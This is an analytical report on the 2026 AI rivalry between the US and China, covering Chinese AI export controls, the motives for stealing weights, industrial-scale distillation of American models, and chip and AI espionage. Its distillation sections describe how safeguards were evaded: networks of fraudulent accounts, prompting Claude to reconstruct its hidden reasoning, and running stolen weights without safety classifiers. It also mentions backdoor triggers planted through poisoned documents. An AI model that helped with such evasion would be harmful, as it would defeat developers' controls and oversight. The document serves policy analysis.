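The Chinese state's clearest action concerned Chinese models. In June and early July the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, the start-up Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI, including unreleased models. According to Reuters, officials discussed restricting both closed and more open models. They also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. They had not decided on the scope, and two people said the restrictions might apply only to future models.

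For the next three months Chinese developers kept publishing their weights. Webster notes in August that the government could have stopped them but had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for both more open-source AI and "security and controllability". Webster thinks open releases benefit Beijing by spreading the use of Chinese technology around the world, attracting investment to Chinese start-ups and undercutting American developers' high prices, which Beijing may enjoy as an answer to the US chip controls. Because Chinese models are roughly six months behind, Beijing can also expect American developers to encounter new dangers first. It can then close Chinese models if the dangers prove serious.

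On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at the strongest systems. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model over the internet.

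This was still a draft in late October, but a related requirement was already in effect. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that since 16 October companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance. On 22 October Yuyuantantian said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

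By the end of October, Beijing had adopted a registration procedure but had not cut off foreigners from its best models. The draft controls were narrower than the ideas from the summer meetings because they did not restrict online access. The October package also does not appear to have included the plans to punish AI theft under the national security law or to restrict investors.

The draft is closer to the American weight rule of January 2025 than to the directive of June 2026. The draft and the weight rule both concern transfer of the technology and leave online use unrestricted, whereas the directive stopped it. A government that wants to keep a technology has good reason to distinguish transfer from online use, because a developer can cut off an online customer at any time but cannot recall weights that someone else has copied.

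Mythos probably added to the pressure for these controls, but the underlying policy predates the June directive. In April, Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed letting developers release basic open-source tools after a simple filing but requiring them to keep the most sensitive models private or within China. New rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data followed in early June. By then, Chinese models were also good enough to be worth protecting. Reuters reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

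The controls don't look like retaliation either. They could hurt American businesses that run cheap Chinese models on their own servers, but Beijing let two of its best-known developers complete registration within a week and exempted online access. A government trying to punish American users would have delayed registration and restricted online access too. The controls look more like China's 2023 ban on exporting rare-earth processing technology, which was also meant to protect a strong domestic industry.

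### Whether withholding a model invites theft

Andrew Lohn of CSET told a congressional commission in April that restricting Mythos gave China another reason to steal it. Because Chinese agencies cannot try the model, he argues, "they have to steal it" to find out what it can do. Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently, but have grown because the best models now give a direct advantage in cyber operations. The developers have also become targets because their models have found thousands of software flaws that are still unpatched, and an attacker could use a stolen list of them immediately.

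The request in Singapore and the officials' questions about access support the idea that someone in China wanted to examine Mythos. But an agency does not need the weights if it only wants to know how good the model is. It could secretly use the account of one of the roughly 200 firms in Glasswing, which should be much easier than copying a huge, closely guarded file. It could also study the flaws Mythos has found once the fixes for them become public.

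Since July, China has been able to use Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This weakens Lohn's argument, which he made before Fable existed, but does not refute it. Anthropic bans Chinese users, though Osawa's report shows that many have got past such bans. Fable's safeguards are a more serious obstacle because they block the cyber tasks that Chinese agencies would most want to test. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal method of bypassing them. A Chinese tester could therefore learn a lot about the model's general ability but would still have to guess how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

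Testing would also leave a stronger motive for theft, which is to use the model without Anthropic's restrictions. Fable's customers have to accept Anthropic's classifiers, let it store their data for 30 days and risk losing their accounts. Because the classifiers are separate systems, someone with the weights and enough chips could run the model privately without them. That would appeal to an intelligence service even if Anthropic let it test Mythos every day. A supervised trial might satisfy Chinese officials who only want to know how dangerous the model is, but it could make theft more tempting to others by showing that the model is worth having.

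Lohn himself describes China's incentives as mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services at home and has held back purchases of American chips. Chinese developers mostly aim for cheap models that spread widely, which doesn't require having the best model. A stolen model's makers may also have trained it to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and studies have found that as few as 250 planted documents can create such a trigger. This is a good reason not to run a stolen model inside a Chinese ministry, but it matters less to hackers who would run it on isolated computers and check whether its attacks work. Lohn notes that a Chinese attacker has already used Anthropic's models against real victims.

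His claim about testing would be easier to judge if developers published how often attackers try to steal each model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could provide a comparison, because in June the company limited it to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request and planned a wider release within weeks. If theft attempts fell after the public could use the model, curiosity about withheld models would look like an important motive, but if they continued at the same rate, attackers probably wanted the weights for their own use.

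Even if Lohn is right, his argument is about access to a model, not the security of its weights. Anthropic could protect the weights of Mythos much better without making the model harder for outsiders to test, and could offer supervised tests without weakening that protection. Withholding a model may give China an extra reason to steal it, so a developer that does this needs stronger protection against theft.

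## Distillation of American models

Stealing a closed model's weights is difficult, but a developer can distill the model without them, by collecting its answers and training another model on those answers. In 2026 American AI companies, and then three US agencies, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale through services that do not accept Chinese customers. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless and the practice normal. By December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. Distillation has probably helped keep the gap that small, but nobody has shown how much it has helped.

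### What a model's answers can teach

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. In the classic form of distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". Companies that sell access to closed models rarely reveal these in full, so an outsider usually has to work with the finished text. The outsider sends the teacher a prompt x, records its answer y, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce

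−log q(y | x)

where q(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer to that prompt. Averaged over enough answers, this quantity is lowest when the student gives each answer as often as the teacher does. The teacher's weights do not appear in the calculation. Anyone with an account can therefore do this, and the student can have a completely different design.

Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, says that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

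A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria for use in reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the student tries many answers and the developer reinforces those with high grades. This could let the student do more than imitate the teacher, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

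Distillation has limits, however. The student learns to imitate the teacher only on prompts similar to those the developer sent. It must already have a good grasp of language and general knowledge, which takes a long and expensive training run. Companies often hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, and Anthropic reports that DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Anthropic also considers the teacher's safeguards unlikely to carry over to the student.

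Distillation saves computing power because American data centres produce the answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use from one expensive query. Reuters concludes that distillation could undercut the US chip controls. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more necessary, since large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips. Both can be right, because a developer with few chips gains from distillation but would gain more with more chips.

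### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). Google wrote about distillation in a threat report the same year, and by April all three leading US developers had accused China of training on their outputs, according to Lohn.

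Anthropic published the most detailed figures. Its February disclosure covered three Chinese developers. In June it added Alibaba in a letter reported by Reuters (Freifeld 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for the first three developers together |
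| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign allegedly lasted from 22 April to 5 June, which would mean about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might need that many, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. Anthropic says the developers buy access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

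On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

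There is good evidence that large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also supports chip controls and has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American models.

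The agencies were less careful in their advisory about what the distilled data did. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3, the models that made it famous. Most of the 12 did not exist when R1 came out in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, but they cannot explain its original success.

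The agencies also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure with V3 in December 2024, before most of the listed models were available.

### Companies, officials and the army

The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this alleges the government knew about the campaigns, not that it directed them. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed are consistent with this. They encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not tell companies to distil American models, according to AsiaOne.

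Some state institutions also use the technique. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that Chinese military researchers have trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found similar evidence, including of uses in public security, in dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. These systems are mostly small and specialised. The findings show that the armed forces benefit from American outputs, but not that they organised the much larger commercial campaigns.

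### Beijing's defence

China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no legal basis and called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

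The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), but Chinese developers publish those models for others to use. The American complaint is about false accounts and about training rival models on outputs whose terms of use restrict it. The ministry's statement does not address either point or deny that the six companies used American outputs.

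Its legal argument is stronger. Lohn told a congressional commission that it was uncertain whether US laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage prohibit this kind of distillation. Two weeks earlier, senators had introduced a bill to deal with it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover it.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. According to a US official quoted by Reuters, they told the US Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. They have little reason to go further, because policing distillation would help American companies create a technological chokepoint over China. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told ABC News (*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI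 development*, 2026) that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining such a chokepoint.

In July, the US Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions over covert distillation and put Entity List designations "on the table" too, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In a September statement, China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The ministry threatened to retaliate for government penalties, but not for the steps American developers had been taking for months to ban accounts and strengthen their defences.

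### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne's report does not name the official or the two people. Anthropic takes a position between the two views, attributing Chinese advances "in significant part" to American models.

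Developers use distilled answers mainly in the last stages of training, when a small amount of good data can greatly change how a model handles code or long tasks. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges could therefore matter despite their small volume. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 58 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, according to the model's technical report.

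Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that alarmed Washington in the summer, illustrates both points. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was available for only three days in June and then again from 1 July. Moonshot was already showing Kimi K3 in Shanghai on 18 July, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Moonshot therefore had about three weeks at most to collect and use Fable's answers. That may have been enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to build one. Moonshot could also learn from older American models, so the total American contribution was probably larger than Fable's alone.

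Chinese developers had considerable strengths of their own. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and China publishes more AI research than any other country, according to Jin and colleagues. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's reduced-capability H800 chips.

The best argument for the American view is that Chinese developers stay close, perhaps a few months behind, with a fraction of the chips. Something must make up the difference, but better engineering could do that too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying in general is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, because developers with many chips can also copy ideas from those with few, especially when the latter publish their models. This argument applies better to research ideas than to distillation, because a leading developer has less to gain from the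 outputs of a weaker model.

### Two measures of the gap

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. His calculation measures general ability, because it uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a range of standard tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) looks only at cybersecurity, where finding and exploiting software flaws often takes many steps.

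Neither figure measures the full gap between American and Chinese developers. Raschka left out models the public cannot use, and the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released. A gap measured in months also changes suddenly when either side launches a model. Distilled models may do better on standard tests than in real work, because developers can collect answers to similar questions.

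The longer gap in cybersecurity is what one would expect if distillation mattered a great deal. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so Chinese developers can collect fewer good answers there than in ordinary programming. But the two studies used different tests and appeared seven weeks apart, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may simply be better than the models available in October. Comparing many skills on the same date would be a better test. The American account would be much more convincing if Chinese models consistently lagged most where American models refuse to answer.

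Raschka also puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, although Amazon has no trouble getting chips. Chinese developers may be better at building open models, or they may gain from ignoring terms of use that an American company has to respect. The comparison does not show which, but it shows that plenty of chips and a location in the United States are not enough to keep up.

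### Refusing to sell a service

Chinese developers obtained answers in bulk from the leading American models, even though the companies that made them had refused to do business in China. Refusing to sell is a weak form of denial when a company serves millions of other customers over the internet. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Stricter identity checks drive away honest customers. The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, but this would sometimes give worse answers to customers wrongly suspected of distillation.

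The same Chinese companies combined evasion with substitution by using answers from American models to improve their own models, which then competed with the American ones. Unlike chip smuggling, which eased the pressure to use domestic products, distillation improves them.

Developers who distill American models may still depend on them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly suggested in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation.

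### Whether distillation replaces theft

For a commercial developer, distillation is in some ways better than stealing weights. The developer can put the skills it wants into a model designed for its own chips and customers, while American data centres produce the answers it trains on. A stolen model would need a large number of scarce chips to run. If a company that releases its models openly, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, published a stolen copy of Claude, someone would probably recognise it. Theft is also clearly a crime, whereas the law on distillation is unsettled.

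Stolen weights would make distillation more effective. A developer with the weights could see the model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which an account does not provide, and could collect as many answers as its chips allowed without anyone watching. An intelligence service that wants a model like Mythos for cyberattacks has even more reason to want the weights, because it cannot distil a model it cannot access. Distillation from public models therefore does little to reduce the motive for stealing the most dangerous ones.

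If American companies closed off distillation completely, stolen weights would become more valuable to Chinese developers. The increase would depend on how much their progress relies on the outputs of American models. If distillation explains most of that progress, as Washington believes, they would lose their main means of keeping up. The Chinese government might then decide to steal weights for them, which would make better protection for weights more urgent. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese developers would fall somewhat further behind and put more effort into their own research.

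Distillation is unlikely to be blocked completely, however. The six companies drew on models from several American developers, so if one developer banned them, they would turn to another. Moonshot also drew on an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone can download. A June article in the legal journal Just Security argued that companies' technical defences would not deter Chinese developers and that the government should step in.

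Developments in 2026 support that assessment. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and was nearly twice as large as the three earlier ones combined, though part of the increase may reflect better detection. The visible response to tighter defences was more false accounts, but attempts to steal weights would be harder for the public to see.

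## Espionage, cyber intrusions and the evidence on sabotage

There appears to be no publicly documented case of the Chinese state sabotaging an American or allied chip or AI project since the first US chip controls in October 2022. Theft of chip and AI secrets for Chinese companies is well documented, but it began long before the controls, and the known cases are too few to show whether it has increased since. The hardest case to classify is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group with hidden access to American infrastructure. US agencies believe it intends to use this access to cause disruption in a crisis. The group was active well before the controls, and Chinese officials have reportedly linked its intrusions to American support for Taiwan.

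### The search for sabotage

Some writers use the word "sabotage" without describing any. Eastman (2026), in *China's Three-Front War on American AI*, a post on a conservative blog, uses it in the headline, but the summary describes attempts to stir up American concern about data centres. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that American AI developers are vulnerable to both theft and sabotage. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that found some attacks could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and Chinese-made parts could give an attacker a way in. Arnold does not name a case in which China has used such a weakness to cause damage. If Gladstone's estimate is roughly right, cost is not what has held China back. Beijing may see little to gain from such attacks, fear the consequences, or have carried some out undetected.

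The campaigns against data centres are a borderline case of sabotage, because a foreign campaign that deliberately stopped a data centre would disrupt a rival's project. OpenAI has linked some Chinese influence operations to arguments against building data centres, and on 3 November 2026 American voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) points out that the existence of these campaigns does not prove they influenced any voters. Residents also had their own reasons to object, such as electricity prices, water use and noise.

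The spy allegations around Nvidia are another borderline case, because they damaged the company. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected that Megaspeed's Alice Huang had cultivated a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive to learn about the company for China's Ministry of State Security. The chief executive resigned for a time, and investors lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argues that if the allegations are true, China will have disrupted one of America's most important technology companies. But the alleged purpose was to gather information, and the disruption came from the exposure of the affair, so this would be espionage rather than sabotage even if investigators confirm everything. Beijing denies the allegations, and Nvidia's board has said it has no reason to believe that company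 secrets were compromised.

The finding of no known sabotage rests on a limited number of news reports and policy papers, mostly in English. A systematic search would also cover court records, insurance claims and accident investigations in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Even such a search could miss sabotage that looked like an accident.

### Theft of chip and AI secrets

Prosecutors have brought several cases over stolen chip and AI secrets, though not all of the secrets were going to China.

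| Target | Period of the theft | Who stood to benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2022 to April 2023 | Chinese start-ups, including the thief's own | Conviction for trade-secret theft |
| TSMC, 2-nanometre process | August 2023 to June 2025 | A Japanese equipment supplier | Final prison sentences |
| TSMC, 21 documents | 2023 to 2024 | A new chip-materials company in China | Indictment |
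| Nanya, a Taiwanese memory maker | Not reported | An engineer who allegedly wanted a job in China | Indictment |

The Google case is the best documented. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents while working for Google. They described the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train and run large models, not the models' weights. During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

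In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to help two state-controlled organisations. On 20 August a judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the theft convictions but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

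Two months later, Washington nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). A government can impose sanctions on less evidence than a criminal court requires, so the sanctions do not contradict the ruling. The case remains good evidence that trade secrets were stolen for Chinese companies, but weak evidence that the Chinese state directed the theft.

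The TSMC case with the heaviest sentences involved Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and had no connection to China. A former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit wanted TSMC's secrets to help his new employer win orders. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports sentences of ten, six, three and two years for him and three other engineers. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Attributing every theft from Taiwan's chip industry to China would therefore overstate the number of Chinese thefts.

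Ten days before that ruling, prosecutors announced charges in a case that does involve China. They accuse a former TSMC manager of trying to leak core technologies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) reports that he allegedly worked with a man from Hong Kong to set up a company in China that would analyse chip materials. TSMC discovered the copying itself and recovered all 21 documents. The man from Hong Kong has died, and prosecutors are seeking seven years in prison for the manager.

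*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) lists four former employees as defendants, while the other reports mention only the manager. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the investigation grew out of an inquiry into an alleged spy network linked to China's military. The Chinese state may therefore have had a larger role here than in Ding's case, but the origin of the investigation does not show that the military ordered the theft.

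Prosecutors say the Nanya engineer collected confidential information to get a well-paid job in China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).

ASML also disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential data about its technology. Earlier, in 2018, a California jury found that XTAL, a start-up founded by former ASML employees, had stolen ASML's software secrets. XTAL had links to a Chinese company, but ASML rejected the suggestion that it had been the victim of a national conspiracy.

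Stolen documents are of limited use for making chips. Lohn notes that EUV machines are hard to build even with stolen designs, and that keeping them running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. This helps explain why the reported Chinese EUV project relied on former ASML staff. He warns that such knowledge is becoming easier to steal because companies now write it down for AI agents to use.

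### Whether the controls increased theft

Chinese theft of technology is much older than the chip controls. More than twenty years ago, Chinese hackers attacked the US government and defence contractors in a campaign known as Titan Rain. In 2009, hackers stole intellectual property from large American technology companies in Operation Aurora. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not hack companies for commercial gain. Lohn remembers optimism about such an agreement and says he hears less optimism today.

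Warnings about the scale of the problem also predate the controls. Arnold quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, as saying in January 2022 that Chinese theft was "more brazen, more damaging than ever before" and that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every 12 hours. The first chip package came nine months later.

The dates of the known thefts are mixed evidence on whether export controls prompted them. Ding started in May 2022, and XTAL's founders had left ASML years earlier, but the China-linked TSMC case began after the October 2022 package. Hacking against Taiwan's chip companies was also reported both before and after the package. In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported that hackers it linked to China had broken into at least seven of them over two years. In July 2025 the American security company Proofpoint reported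 that three groups aligned with China had targeted the industry that spring. Proofpoint thought the attacks probably reflected China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips, particularly in light of export controls.

The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the number of thefts, partly because cases take years to reach court. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after the thefts began, so a rise in indictments in 2026 may reflect thefts from 2023 or 2024. Changes in laws and police priorities also affect the count. Taiwan did not make it a specific crime to steal "national core" technology for a foreign power until 2022, so the first China-linked case under that law was bound to come after the controls.

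The controls could still plausibly have increased theft. If a Chinese company can no longer buy a machine or hire a foreign supplier to service it, a person who knows how the machine works becomes more valuable. Denial would then raise the price companies pay for stolen knowledge, much as it raised the price of smuggled Nvidia chips, and engineers could steal for the money without instructions from Beijing. Anthropic's refusal to let China test Mythos may have given Chinese intelligence services another motive. To test whether the controls increased theft, researchers would need to sort cases by the date the theft began and compare technologies that Washington restricted with similar ones that it did not.

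### Volt Typhoon

A Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon broke into critical infrastructure on the US mainland and in Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. Microsoft and the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance exposed the group on 24 May 2023. According to Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, its victims included organisations in communications, utilities, transport, shipping and government. Microsoft concluded with "medium confidence" that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

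US agencies were firmer in February 2024, when CISA, the NSA and the FBI said the group was positioning itself for disruptive or destructive attacks in a major crisis or conflict. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* attributes the campaign to military hackers and says it showed an ability to sabotage American military capabilities. These accounts all describe pre-positioning. Bamber and Shelley classify the incident as data theft and the misuse of hijacked systems, and list no disruption.

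The campaign started too early to be a response to the chip packages. Bamber and Shelley date it from mid-2021, more than a year before the first package in October 2022. The three US agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which puts the start in early 2019 or before. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap* that China spent the past decade building up its ability to penetrate American water, energy, telecoms and transport systems. The American measures against ZTE and Huawei are about as old, so the timing does not rule them out as a motive.

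The choice of targets makes retaliation an unlikely motive. Hackers who wanted to punish the United States for cutting off Huawei would have had little reason to concentrate on ports, water utilities and Guam. They make much more sense as preparation for a war over Taiwan, in which the United States would have to move forces and supplies across the Pacific.

Chinese officials reportedly gave a similar explanation when they met members of the outgoing Biden administration in Geneva in December 2024. People familiar with the meeting described it to the Wall Street Journal. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes the Journal's account, in which the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* adds that the American officials concluded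 that China wanted to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

This is weaker evidence than a confession, because the remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", most but not all of the Americans present took them as an admission, and the sources are unnamed. Beijing has publicly denied responsibility. Whatever the original motive for the intrusions, Chinese officials had a reason to mention Taiwan, because a threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. But they could have mentioned chips for the same reason. Washington issued its third package of chip export controls that same month, and SecurityWeek's account of the meeting doesn't include any complaint about it.

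It is harder to tell whether later activity began before or after the controls. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on research into a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks, reportedly including Energy Department facilities and utilities. Counting back three years from October 2026 puts its start around October 2023, the month of the second chip package. But the group's need to replace what the American crackdown had destroyed explains the new network more directly than the chip controls do. The report still matters for AI because the Energy Department runs national laboratories with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, though it is not clear which of its facilities the hackers reached.

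Volt Typhoon's access to utilities could also be used against AI companies. A large AI data centre draws hundreds of megawatts, so an attacker who cut off the local power supply could stop it without breaking into the developer's network. China may therefore already have part of what it would need to sabotage American AI projects, even if it acquired this access for a war over Taiwan.

Ferren and colleagues say that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour. They want the United States to impose heavier consequences for Chinese hacking, and suggest export controls as one way to do so. If Washington took that advice, hacking would become a cause of technology denial, and a later observer who saw both increase could easily conclude that the denial had caused the hacking.

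### What eight rounds of denial can rule out

Between October 2022 and November 2026 there were at least eight rounds of American denial after which China might have turned to sabotage:

- the chip packages of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024
- the rule on model weights of January 2025
- the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 of April 2025
- the affiliates rule of September 2025
- the directive on Fable and Mythos of June 2026
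- the rule on remote access to chips of November 2026

Suppose that no sabotage followed any of them. A simple calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how much that would tell us. If each round has the same chance p of leading to sabotage, and the rounds are independent, the chance of seeing none in eight rounds is

(1 − p)^8

The chance of eight rounds without sabotage falls to 5 per cent when the true rate per round, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31 per cent, and is smaller at any higher rate. That makes 31 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The eight rounds are also consistent with a rate of zero.

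The calculation assumes that the public would learn of every act. If only a share d becomes known, the chance of a known act in each round is d × p, and the limit on p rises to 31 per cent divided by d. If half of all acts become known, the limit is about 62 per cent. If fewer than 31 per cent become known, even sabotage after every round would be consistent with what we see. For comparison, Epoch AI's middle guess is that about a quarter of chip smuggling becomes public.

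| Assumption | 95% upper limit on sabotage per round |
|---|---|
| Eight independent rounds, every act becomes known | 31% |
| Eight independent rounds, half of all acts become known | 62% |
| Eight independent rounds, a quarter of all acts become known | No limit |
| Only four independent rounds, every act becomes known | 53% |
| Eight independent rounds, one case of sabotage found, every act becomes known | 47% |

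The true limit is higher because the rounds are not really independent. The same leadership in Beijing responded to all eight, and if it had decided in 2022 that sabotage was too dangerous, the later rounds would mostly repeat that decision. Some rounds also came too close together to separate the reactions to them, as when the weight rule appeared six weeks after the third chip package. The trade truce gave China the same reason for restraint in both 2026 rounds. If the eight rounds carry only as much information as four independent ones, the limit rises to 53 per cent, even assuming every act of sabotage becomes known.

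Some rounds also gave China little to react to. The weight rule never took effect, and Anthropic was already withholding most of what the June 2026 directive denied China. The November 2026 rule was less than three weeks old in early December, and Volt Typhoon had been active for about two years before Microsoft exposed it, so sabotage in response to the latest rounds may not have happened yet or may not have been exposed.

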